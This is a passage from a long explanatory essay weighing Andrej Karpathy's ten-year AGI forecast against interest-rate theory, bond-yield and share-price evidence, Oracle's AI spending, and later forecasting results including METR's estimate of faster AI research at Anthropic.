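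Narayanan and Kapoor expect growth similar to what Karpathy expects, but very different politics. They think that people can stay in charge and that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI systems.

Whether Karpathy was forecasting transformative AI depends on the definition of "transformative". Chow and colleagues count an AI as transformative if it raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction, and Karpathy's forecast met neither condition. But he also described a society losing control of its machines, which would surely be as large a change as the Industrial Revolution was in Britain, even if growth stayed the same. He was pessimistic about how rich AI would make people, but he expected life to become as strange as anything Patel described.

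### What interest rates would show

Karpathy and Patel could not settle their argument during the podcast. People who lend money for thirty years have to take a view on the distant future, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using those lenders' judgment as a test. They first did so in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which they later turned into an academic paper.

The test uses the *real interest rate*, the return a lender earns above inflation. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have little reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone also see little point in saving, which raises the rate too. Share prices are harder to interpret because rapid growth might raise them, while extinction would make them worthless.

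Economists call the simplest version of this relationship the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. Rho (*ρ*) measures impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. Theta (*θ*) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

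| Growth per year | Size after ten years | Real interest rate if *ρ* is 1 percent and *θ* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.22 times | 3 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.63 times | 6 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.59 times | 11 percent |
| 20 percent | 6.19 times | 21 percent |
| 30 percent | 13.8 times | 31 percent |

The value of *θ* is uncertain, and Chow and colleagues report that economists usually use values equivalent to between 0.5 and 5. Even at 0.5, growth of 20 percent would mean a real interest rate of 11 percent. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 1 percent risk adds about one percentage point to the rate.

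Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates, because people save more when the future might turn out badly. Chow and colleagues' version of the rule for uncertain growth subtracts half of *θ*² times the variance of growth from the rate. With *θ* at 1, growth would need a standard deviation of about 60 percentage points a year to bring a rate of 21 percent down to 3 percent, so ordinary uncertainty could not keep rates that low if people firmly expected 20 percent growth.

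Chow and colleagues also tested the relationship against data. They compared yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher where expected growth was higher. But American inflation-linked bonds date only from 1997, and none of the countries had long-run growth anywhere near 20 percent, so applying the result to AGI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

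The original post noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. It concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

### What the test could miss

The economics blog Marginal Revolution objected in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that "economic growth" is "not really one thing". The economist Philip Trammell had already worked out one way this matters, and Chow and colleagues accept it. If growth brings new things to buy, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich people get. For example, someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for aging may save more to afford it. The interest rate would then stay low even though investors expected enormous growth.

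Another limit is that long-term bond yields barely rise when investors think a jump in growth is possible but unlikely. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent until 2036 and may then jump to 20 percent for the next twenty years. With the values in the table, investors who were certain of the jump would demand a real yield of nearly 15 percent on a 30-year bond. The yield would be a little over 5 percent if they thought the chance of a jump was 50 percent, and about 3.3 percent if they thought it was 10 percent. If they expected no jump, they would accept 3 percent.

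The yield stays so low because a bond's fixed payment is worth most if its holder has not become rich, and investors price the bond accordingly. Low yields are therefore much stronger evidence against widespread confidence in explosive growth than against a widespread belief that it has a moderate chance of happening. The ten-year bonds that newspapers usually quote are also poorly suited to testing Karpathy's date, since a bond bought in December 2026 matures little more than a year after his ten years are up.

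### How yields moved when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the releases made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen.

They fell instead, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the dates by whether the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier or later. The drop was concentrated around the 17 dates when the forecast moved earlier, when a drop should have been least likely.

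The evidence is fairly strong for a short period around each release. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, the drop was statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 days on either side.

The meaning of the fall in yields is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in the title of an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, since falling yields seem to imply lower expected growth. In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI moved when models came out.

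In their simplest model, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. The growth figure is hard to believe, because thirty such releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich economy's normal growth.

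Lower bond yields have other explanations that don't require investors to expect less growth. AI may enrich shareholders, while people who buy safe bonds save more because they expect to fall behind. The gains may also go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn. Kung and Paron also question the gloomy interpretation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In related work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer and lowers their yield.

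According to Andrews and Farboodi, a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of models that companies keep private. This makes the puzzle harder, because a theory that treats all AI progress as the same kind of news cannot explain the difference.

Some evidence from outside the bond market points toward faster growth. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that technology companies' spending on AI, combined with the industry's own forecasts, implies high expected growth, though with great uncertainty. The executives who approve the spending may simply be more optimistic than government bond investors.

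### Real yields in 2026

Real yields in 2026 were high by recent standards. Halperin put the 30-year yield at 2.75 percent at the end of March, and Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put it at around 3 percent in August, near an 18-year high. The ten-year yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December, up 1.06 points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, gave a slightly higher figure four days later.

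In the table, a real yield of 3 percent corresponds to growth of 2 percent, which is Karpathy's figure. The match is partly luck, because a year earlier the same calculation with the ten-year yield would have given less than 1 percent growth, and few people thought that long-run growth had more than doubled since then.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from AI. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent increase in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it raised expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If the same share applied to the ten-year real yield, AI would account for about 0.2 percentage points of the year's increase. The investors Robertson interviewed put more weight on borrowing by AI companies and governments, which raises yields even if the borrowed money produces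 no growth.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found even less sign of an AI effect. The natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the days around AI releases, their four estimates of this rate fell by totals of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

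Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, modestly raised his estimate of the natural interest rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, expects AI to expand what the economy can produce and hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, which supports Barr's view. Matthew C. Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, adds that they rose from a higher level than real yields in 2026.

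Even the highest of these yields is far below the 15 or 21 percent that would be required if investors confidently expected 20 percent growth. That counts against the people at Karpathy's San Francisco party if they expected both AGI within two years and an economic explosion soon after, but not against Karpathy, who expected the economy to grow much as before.

Interest rates do little to confirm Karpathy's forecast of 2 percent growth either, because a bond trader could not use them to tell it from AI-driven growth of 5 percent. Halperin told Beckworth that 5 percent growth would be "astounding" but hard to detect in interest rates. In the table, going from 2 to 5 percent growth raises the real rate by three points. Halperin noted that long-term rates had already risen by about that much since the depths of the pandemic, probably for other reasons.

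Interest rates also can't show whether his date for AGI is right. If AGI arrived in 2027 and spread as slowly as he expected, rates might be much the same as if it arrived in 2060.

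## What investors and share prices made of it

Shares ought to be a more direct test of Karpathy's forecast than bonds, because some listed companies were selling the agents he thought could not replace an employee. Patel published the interview on Friday, 17 October 2025, and Karpathy's post on X probably followed on the Saturday. Monday, 20 October was therefore the first full trading day on which investors could react to either.

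### The first two trading days

The main American indexes rose on both days. On the Friday, the S&P 500, the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the Nasdaq each rose 0.5 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 10/17/2025* (2025). On the Monday, the S&P 500 rose 1.1 percent and the Nasdaq, which has more technology companies, rose 1.4 percent, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 10/20/2025* (2025). The S&P 500 ended that day within 0.3 percent of its record.

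Most companies close to the AI boom beat the market on the Monday.

| Index or company | Link to AI | Change on 20 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | Chip makers | +1.6 percent |
| Super Micro Computer | Servers | +5.5 percent |
| AMD | Chips | +3.2 percent |
| Meta | Models and data centers | +2.1 percent |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | +1.6 percent |
| Alphabet | Models and cloud computing | +1.3 percent |
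| Oracle | Cloud computing, with OpenAI as a customer | −5.0 percent, half an hour before the close |

Most of these figures come from *Stock Market Update* (2025), a running commentary by the market news service Briefing.com. It attributed the rally to hopes of a trade deal with China, a possible end to the government shutdown, calmer news from regional banks and strong iPhone sales. Reuters (2025), writing while the market was still open, added good company earnings and noted that the chip index had touched a record, but neither source mentioned Karpathy.

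The figure for Amazon is from the Associated Press' *Wall Street rallies and gets near its all-time high* (2025), which does not mention him either. TBPN Digest put the gain at 1.3 percent and partly credited renewed interest in Amazon's cloud business. The Associated Press, by contrast, reported that the shares held up despite an outage in that business that disrupted the internet for users worldwide.

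TBPN Digest was right that Oracle fell nearly 5 percent on Monday. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* of 3:30 that afternoon called it the worst-performing share in the S&P 500 and attributed the fall to a mixed view of the company in the financial weekly Barron's. Oracle had also been falling before most people could have heard the interview. An earlier *Stock Market Update* reported that it was down 6.9 percent by noon on Friday, and it closed down by about the same amount. By Monday afternoon it had lost nearly 12 percent in two days.

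Oracle's shares fell on the Friday because of the company's own long-range plan. *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand* (Ford, 2025) reported that Oracle had promised annual revenue of $225 billion by fiscal 2030, and that investors had apparently hoped for more from its spending on AI. They also worried about how quickly it could find the land, electricity and chips for new data centers. Briefing.com stressed Oracle's willingness to spend faster in the near term, which would squeeze its profits. A ten-year forecast should also make investors worry about spending now and earning later, but Oracle's shareholders reached these concerns independently of Karpathy.

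### What an event study needs

Economists use an *event study* to check whether a piece of news moved a share. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the market, and then subtract that movement from what happened on the day:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βM*)

*R* is the share's return that day and *M* is the market's. Beta (*β*) measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and alpha (*α*) is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is what remains of *R* after subtracting *α* and *β* times *M*. It is then compared with the usual size of the share's unexplained daily moves.

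Suppose Amazon has a beta of 1.2 and no drift. The market rose 1.1 percent, so Amazon's expected gain was 1.3 percent, and its actual gain of 1.6 percent leaves an abnormal return of 0.3 points. If the shares typically differ from the prediction by 1.5 points a day, 0.3 points is within normal daily variation. With the same beta, Oracle's abnormal return was about −6.3 points, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

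Even so, the calculation doesn't show which news hurt Oracle. Economists can isolate the effect of a piece of news only if it arrives at a known time, surprises people, and comes on a day with little other news. Karpathy's forecast wasn't much of a surprise, since he had written about a "decade of agents" in January and repeated the phrase in June, and it came out amid plenty of other news. In their study of bond yields, Andrews and Farboodi could average over 30 model releases so that unrelated news would tend to cancel out, but there was only one Karpathy interview to study.

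A clearer case of AI news moving shares sharply had come on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost about 17 percent in a day. Investors were alarmed because a cheap but capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggested that AI might need fewer chips, so the shares fell on news of faster progress.

The calm in share prices on 20 October could mean that investors ignored Karpathy, or that they had never expected AGI soon. TBPN Digest leaned toward the second explanation, writing that public investors saw AI spending as ordinary expansion by large cloud companies. Someone who bought Amazon for its cloud business was not counting on AGI by a particular date. Share prices that Monday fit both explanations, so they don't show how much the market trusted the AI companies' promises.

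Prices did not fall after people had time to digest the interview, either. On 28 October all three main indexes were adding to the previous day's records, according to Choe's *PayPal and UPS are sparking a late-session rally* (2025). The next day Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Soars as Trump Fuels Hopes of China Blackwell Sales* (2025) linked that rise to President Trump's plan to discuss the company's chips with Xi Jinping. It would be wrong to treat either Nvidia's record or Oracle's fall as a verdict on Karpathy.

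### The bubble warnings came first

Central bankers had been debating the risk of a bubble for two weeks when Fortune ran its headline about popping the AI bubble. On 8 October Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in *Opportunity in a Time of Change* (2025) that share valuations were "heading toward levels we saw during the bullishness about the internet". The Bank of England issued a warning the same day, according to Reuters' *Markets face 'sharp correction' if mood sours on AI or Fed freedom* (2025). By 12 October Bloomberg's *Stock Bubble Dread Grips Central Bankers in Washington* (2025) was describing a "chorus of warnings".

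The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) comes closest to Karpathy's subject. It lists "disappointing AI capability/adoption progress" among the things that could make investors expect lower earnings. Five companies made up close to 30 percent of the S&P 500, a larger share than at any time in 50 years, so a fall in AI shares would hurt anyone who owned the index. American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the dot-com bubble on one measure that compares prices with past earnings. Relative to the earnings expected over the next year, they were cheaper than at that peak but still expensive.

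The committee also worried that a breakthrough could change how much infrastructure AI needs, a possibility investors had already faced with DeepSeek. Data center owners can therefore lose money if AI improves too slowly, or if it improves in a way that makes their data centers unnecessary. This makes it risky to infer share prices from an AGI date, whether the date is near or distant.

Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, was worried about share prices but fairly hopeful about AI. In the BBC's *America's top banker sounds warning on US stock market fall*, he called himself "far more worried than others" about a serious fall, which he thought could come within six months to two years. He put the chance of a correction at 30 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Yet on 14 October he compared AI to the early internet, which had produced Google and YouTube as well as a crash, and said that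 overall it would "probably pay off". Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, made a similar comparison that day. He said the promised productivity gains had not yet appeared in the economy, but that a crash in AI shares would not necessarily damage the banks, as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

On 16 October, the day before the interview, Georgieva said the world would be in a very good place if the bet on AI paid off, but asked what would happen if it did not pay off, or not fast enough. JM Financial Services' *Market Speaks* (2025) carried her remarks. Karpathy's forecast of a decade then gave investors a number for "not fast enough", but they had already heard the worry from people whose job is to watch for crashes.

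AI shares fell that November. Commentators mostly blamed high valuations, doubts about further interest rate cuts, and an accounting complaint by Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008. Burry's complaint was about how long AI chips last, which matters a good deal to investors if agents are ten years away.

### What a seven-year delay costs

Investors value future money at less than money today, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. At a discount rate of 12 percent a year, the value today of $100 received in *t* years is

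100 / 1.12^*t*

At a discount rate of 12% a year, $100 of profit is worth $71 today if it arrives in three years and $32 if it arrives in ten. A shareholder who had expected AGI profits in 2028 and then accepted Karpathy's ten-year estimate would value the same profits at less than half as much. The profits would have to be 2.2 times as large to make up for the delay.

The loss depends on the discount rate. Risky young companies, whose investors demand the highest returns, suffer most from waiting.

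| Discount rate | $100 in three years | $100 in ten years | Value lost through the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | $79 | $46 | 42 percent |
| 12 percent | $71 | $32 | 55 percent |
| 20 percent | $58 | $16 | 72 percent |

The table treats both dates as certain, which somewhat overstates the loss from delay. If ten years is a median and arrival is equally likely at any moment, the payment might come early, when it is worth the most. At a 12 percent discount rate, the $100 is then worth about $38 instead of $32. A three-year median gives $67 by the same method, so the delay still reduces the value by 43 percent.

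These losses apply only to the part of a share's price that depends on AGI. Suppose 10 percent of a large technology company's value came from profits that investors expected AGI to produce in three years' time. If every investor moved that date to ten years, the share price would drop by 5.5 percent. If the interview persuaded the average investor to add one year, the drop would be about 1.1 percent, too small to stand out from the ordinary daily surprises in the Amazon example. A modest change of mind about AGI could therefore easily have gone unnoticed on 20 October.

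Equipment makes the problem worse. Companies commonly depreciate AI chips, spreading their cost over about six years or less in their accounts. A company that writes off $60 billion of chips evenly over six years subtracts $10 billion from its profits each year. If the chips are useful for only three years, the yearly cost doubles to $20 billion. Burry argued that the big cloud companies were overstating their profits by assuming too long a life for chips that newer models would soon make obsolete.

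Chips bought in October 2025 will be fully depreciated by October 2028 or October 2031, depending on who is right about the accounts. Karpathy's date for AGI is October 2035. A company that needs AGI to earn back its investment would have to replace its chips at least once before then, and perhaps two or three times. It wouldn't have to replace everything, because buildings and power connections last longer.

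This weakens a comparison Karpathy made. Patel had asked him whether the industry was overbuilding, since it was on course to multiply the world's AI computing power by ten within a year or two and perhaps by more than a hundred by 2030. Karpathy recalled the telecommunications companies of the late 1990s, which created a bubble while laying the groundwork for an internet that "only came a decade later". Much of their fiber-optic cable was still usable when demand arrived. But a chip that sits idle for a decade is close to worthless, so an AI company that builds ten years early is left with much less of value.

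Oracle was among the companies most exposed to a delay. TBPN Digest put Oracle's infrastructure commitment at roughly $300 billion over five years, which the company was counting on OpenAI's revenue to justify. It concluded that either OpenAI would be worth several trillion dollars or Oracle had massively overspent. It also cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who had noted that more than $1 trillion was now committed to the wider bet. TBPN Digest argued that this spending made sense only if the technology improved dramatically within three to five years, before the data centers lost their value, and called this "the real deadline, not any researcher's AGI prediction".

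That is the best version of the argument that delay hurts investors, because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI. It is also less damaging to Karpathy's optimism than it first appears, because he expected agents to improve throughout the decade, and dramatic improvement by 2030 is compatible with AGI in 2035. The argument depends on how much customers will pay for agents that are much better than those of 2025 but still cannot do everything.

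### Useful products without AGI

Karpathy thought customers would want a lot of agents. He told Patel twice that he did not know of any overbuilding, and he expected people to "gobble up" the computing power under construction. He pointed out that Claude Code and Codex had hardly existed a year earlier, and that ChatGPT was already in great demand.

But he was talking about demand, and a data center can be full and still lose money. Oracle gave analysts an example of an AI project that brings in $60 billion over six years with a gross margin of 35 percent, which would leave $21 billion after the direct costs of providing the service. According to Ford, The Information had recently found margins of 14 percent on some of Oracle's actual deals. At that margin, the same project would leave $8.4 billion. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence thought margins would probably rise as the business matured.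 Karpathy offered no opinion on any of this, and he cautioned that he was going by his own understanding of what companies were building.

Oracle's example also shows that the company did not plan to wait for Karpathy's AGI, since all of the $60 billion was supposed to arrive within six years. Customers would have to pay for the computing before AGI arrived, either because it was already useful to them or because their own investors kept giving them the money.

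The day after the Monday rally, the podcast AI Daily Brief defended the boom in *Why an AGI Delay Doesn't Mean an AI Bubble* (2025). The host argued that replacing people was not the only measure of AI's impact, or necessarily the main one. He distinguished "builder AI", the work of creating new capabilities, from "applied AI", the much slower work of fitting them into companies with long-established habits. In his view, businesses had barely begun to apply what the models could already do, so they would have plenty to buy even if the next breakthrough was late. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, thought Karpathy's forecast was realistic for large companies because new capabilities take time and a lot of integration work to reach everyday use.

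The podcast is right that a business can profit from AI that falls well short of an employee. A bank saves money when software answers half its customers' questions, even if the software can't do an employee's whole job. But slow adoption is weak reassurance for a worried investor, because although it makes the date of AGI matter less, it also delays revenue from existing products. If companies need eight years to reorganize around the models of 2025, the chips that ran those models will be obsolete before they finish.

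The episode cited Google's processing of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month as a sign of demand. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and this total is roughly 160,000 tokens for every person on Earth. But Google gives much of this use away, for example in search results, so the total is a poor guide to what customers paid, which investors need to know.

### What revenue has shown since

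In 2025, the revenue of the leading AI companies was small compared with their spending plans. Parameter put OpenAI's projected revenue for the year at $13 billion. If Oracle's $300 billion were spread evenly over five years and OpenAI had to cover all of it, OpenAI would owe $60 billion a year, more than four and a half times its projected 2025 revenue. To bring in that much within three years, it would have to grow by about 67 percent a year, and it would have nothing left over for salaries or other suppliers.

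Investors rewarded companies that could already show income from AI. On 30 October 2025 Amazon reported its cloud business's strongest growth in years, and its shares rose more than 12 percent in after-hours trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s stock jumps as AWS cloud growth accelerates* (2025). Amazon also had large businesses outside AI, with total revenue of $180 billion that quarter, so it could withstand being wrong about AI for some years.

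Oracle had much less room for error. In December 2025 it reported spending about $12 billion on data centers and other equipment in one quarter, when analysts had expected $8.25 billion. It also raised its planned spending for the fiscal year by $15 billion, to about $50 billion. The shares fell 11 percent in a day, leaving them 36 percent below their price the day before Karpathy's interview. According to Fortune (2025), the spending was taking longer to turn into cloud revenue than investors wanted.

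Semafor's *Oracle stocks drop amid AI bubble fears* (2025) quoted a view that the market's mood had gone from "giddy optimism to show-me skepticism", and pointed to Oracle's debt of about $100 billion. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told CNBC that Oracle represented "bad behavior in the AI buildout". He contrasted it with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which he said had the cash and customers to justify their expansion. Ajmera and Singh's *Oracle shares slide as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* reported that Oracle's shares fell again in June 2026, losing 12 percent in a day over the company's spending and debt.

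Oracle's experience is good evidence that delay can hurt shareholders, but those delays lasted months or quarters. A company that borrows to build pays interest from the start, so a data center that opens a year late can do serious damage long before anyone knows whether Karpathy was right about 2035. Luria's distinction between Oracle and its richer rivals is more useful to an investor than an AGI date because it shows which companies can survive a wait.

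## The case that ten years was too slow

Some people thought from the start that Karpathy had allowed far too much time, and during 2026 many forecasters came to agree. Dan Schwarz wrote soon after the interview that his timeline was closer to the San Francisco party's than to Karpathy's. It was also shorter than the median forecast at his company, FutureSearch. The company had argued that AI laboratories might focus on winning customers instead of using their models to speed up their own research. That autumn Schwarz looked at five laboratories and found only Anthropic concentrating on speeding up its research, which he counted as light evidence that AI would take over research much later than *AI 2027* had described.

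Miessler expected AGI before 2028 and thought the standard for replacing a worker was not changing. He pointed out that Claude Code had become many times better in the ten months since its launch. He also expected sudden jumps, because an AI product depends on perhaps a thousand separate processes, and a trick that greatly improves one of them can spread quickly to every large lab.

The standard agents have to meet is less fixed than Miessler supposed, because workers can use agents too. An agent working alone has to beat a programmer with her own agent, and she gets better whenever the agent does. But Miessler was right to expect a jump. Karpathy himself described one in programming ten weeks after the interview.

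### What Karpathy said next

On 26 December 2025, Karpathy wrote on X that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He compared the upheaval in software to a magnitude 9 earthquake and the new tools to an alien machine that came without a manual, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. He thought anyone who mastered the tools might become ten times as productive.

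On the No Priors podcast in March 2026, he said that before December 2025 he had written about 80 percent of his code himself and left the rest to an agent, and that in December the proportions reversed. Fortune quotes him as saying he had not "typed like a line of code probably since December", and that a normal person did not realize how dramatic the change was. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026* (2026), a write-up of a talk to company founders, he called December 2025 an inflection point for agents. An AI model drafted the write-up and he checked it.

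Even so, Karpathy warned programmers early in 2026 to watch the agents "like a hawk" if their code mattered, according to The Decoder. He said the agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, rarely asked for clarification, and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He compared their mistakes to those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev".

That comparison to a junior developer matters because in October 2025 he had said that nobody would hand an employee's or intern's work to an agent. A few months later, he was criticizing agents much as a manager might criticize a new hire. The agents had not passed his test for most jobs, but in programming they had come close to passing it at the junior level in far less than ten years.

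He joined Anthropic in May 2026, which changed how much weight his opinions deserve. He had admitted in 2025 that he did not know what the closed labs were working on, and now he could see inside one of them. But he also lost the independence that had made his criticism persuasive. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that by November his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

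In an October 2026 post, Karpathy described how differently people experience AI. He estimated that six billion people had hardly used a language model, one to two billion occasionally used a free chatbot, and 20 million did serious technical work with the best commercial models. He guessed that only about 5,000 had access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories, where thousands of agents could work together for weeks on a single huge software project.

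### Whether he withdrew the ten years

Karpathy did not give a new date for AGI, or for an agent fit to replace an employee, in any of these statements. The article on 凤凰网 follows his change of mind from October 2025 to October 2026, and the only forecast in it is the original ten years. Wiblin's podcast described him as having "completely reversed his view" within two months. That fairly describes his opinion of coding agents, but he never publicly reversed the forecast.

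He had based his ten-year estimate partly on how little coding agents helped him with nanochat, and that reason no longer held. If it had been his only reason, the events of December should have shortened his estimate. But he had also listed faults that better programming does not fix, such as agents' inability to learn on the job.

His later posts suggest that he still took those gaps seriously. In April 2026 he described two groups of people talking past each other. One had watched a free voice chatbot fail to work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and the other had watched a paid coding agent reorganize an entire program in an hour. *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports his explanation that computers can check code and proofs during training and that companies focus on profitable work, while writing and everyday advice have neither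 advantage.

Someone who believes this could expect superb programming agents in 2026 and still not expect AGI until 2035, because AGI by his definition must also do the badly rewarded work. The same belief is also consistent with AGI in 2029. His praise for coding agents shows that one part of the job went much faster than he had expected, but it gives little indication of how long he now thinks the rest will take.

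### Forecasts that came true early

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2023 forecast for remote work had been close to Karpathy's date, concluded in early 2026 that a forecast she had made only weeks before was too low. METR, where she now works, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In January the best model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

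The 12-hour figure is shaky, because METR had few tasks that long and had estimated rather than measured how long people would take on many of them. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone is barely enough to show any improvement. Cotra was more impressed that, of 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

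Cotra also suggested how agents might get around the poor memory that Karpathy complained about. A year-long project usually consists of many pieces that each take a few weeks or less. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, other agents might divide up the project and keep good enough records that no single agent had to remember all of it. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

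By August, Wiblin had written a follow-up to his account of why timelines had lengthened in 2025. He admitted that opinion had already begun to shift back toward shorter ones when he published the first account. The follow-up reviewed seven kinds of evidence, including breakthroughs in mathematics and Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code. He was not entirely convinced, and judged each kind less decisive than it first appeared.

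Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) made the broadest comparison of forecasts with results, scoring superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself against 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, had expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent by 2030. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026.

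The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open problem on the order of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

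He said his forecasts were too slow partly because he was cautious. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. The faster pace continued. Karpathy formed his intuition mostly before 2024, and it may have misled him in the same way.

The company leaders did rather well in Todd's scoring. He thought one could have forecast accurately by expecting whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. They did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five forecasts the site had settled by August, four had failed, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent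 of code.

The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions and counts a late arrival as a miss, whereas Todd considers how late it was. Amodei's forecast is an example, since Anthropic said Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code by the middle of 2026. Karpathy was therefore right about the industry's slogans for 2025, but like many people, he underestimated what came next, at least in programming.

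Todd's results do not test the ten-year forecast. He mostly scored benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, and a model can do very well on all three without being able to run a small office. He also noted that most forecasters, himself included, had been right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The evidence that most persuaded forecasters came from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

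Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup.

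The result depends a good deal on the choices made in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

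Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. News coverage dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but its summary did not limit this to well-specified tasks.

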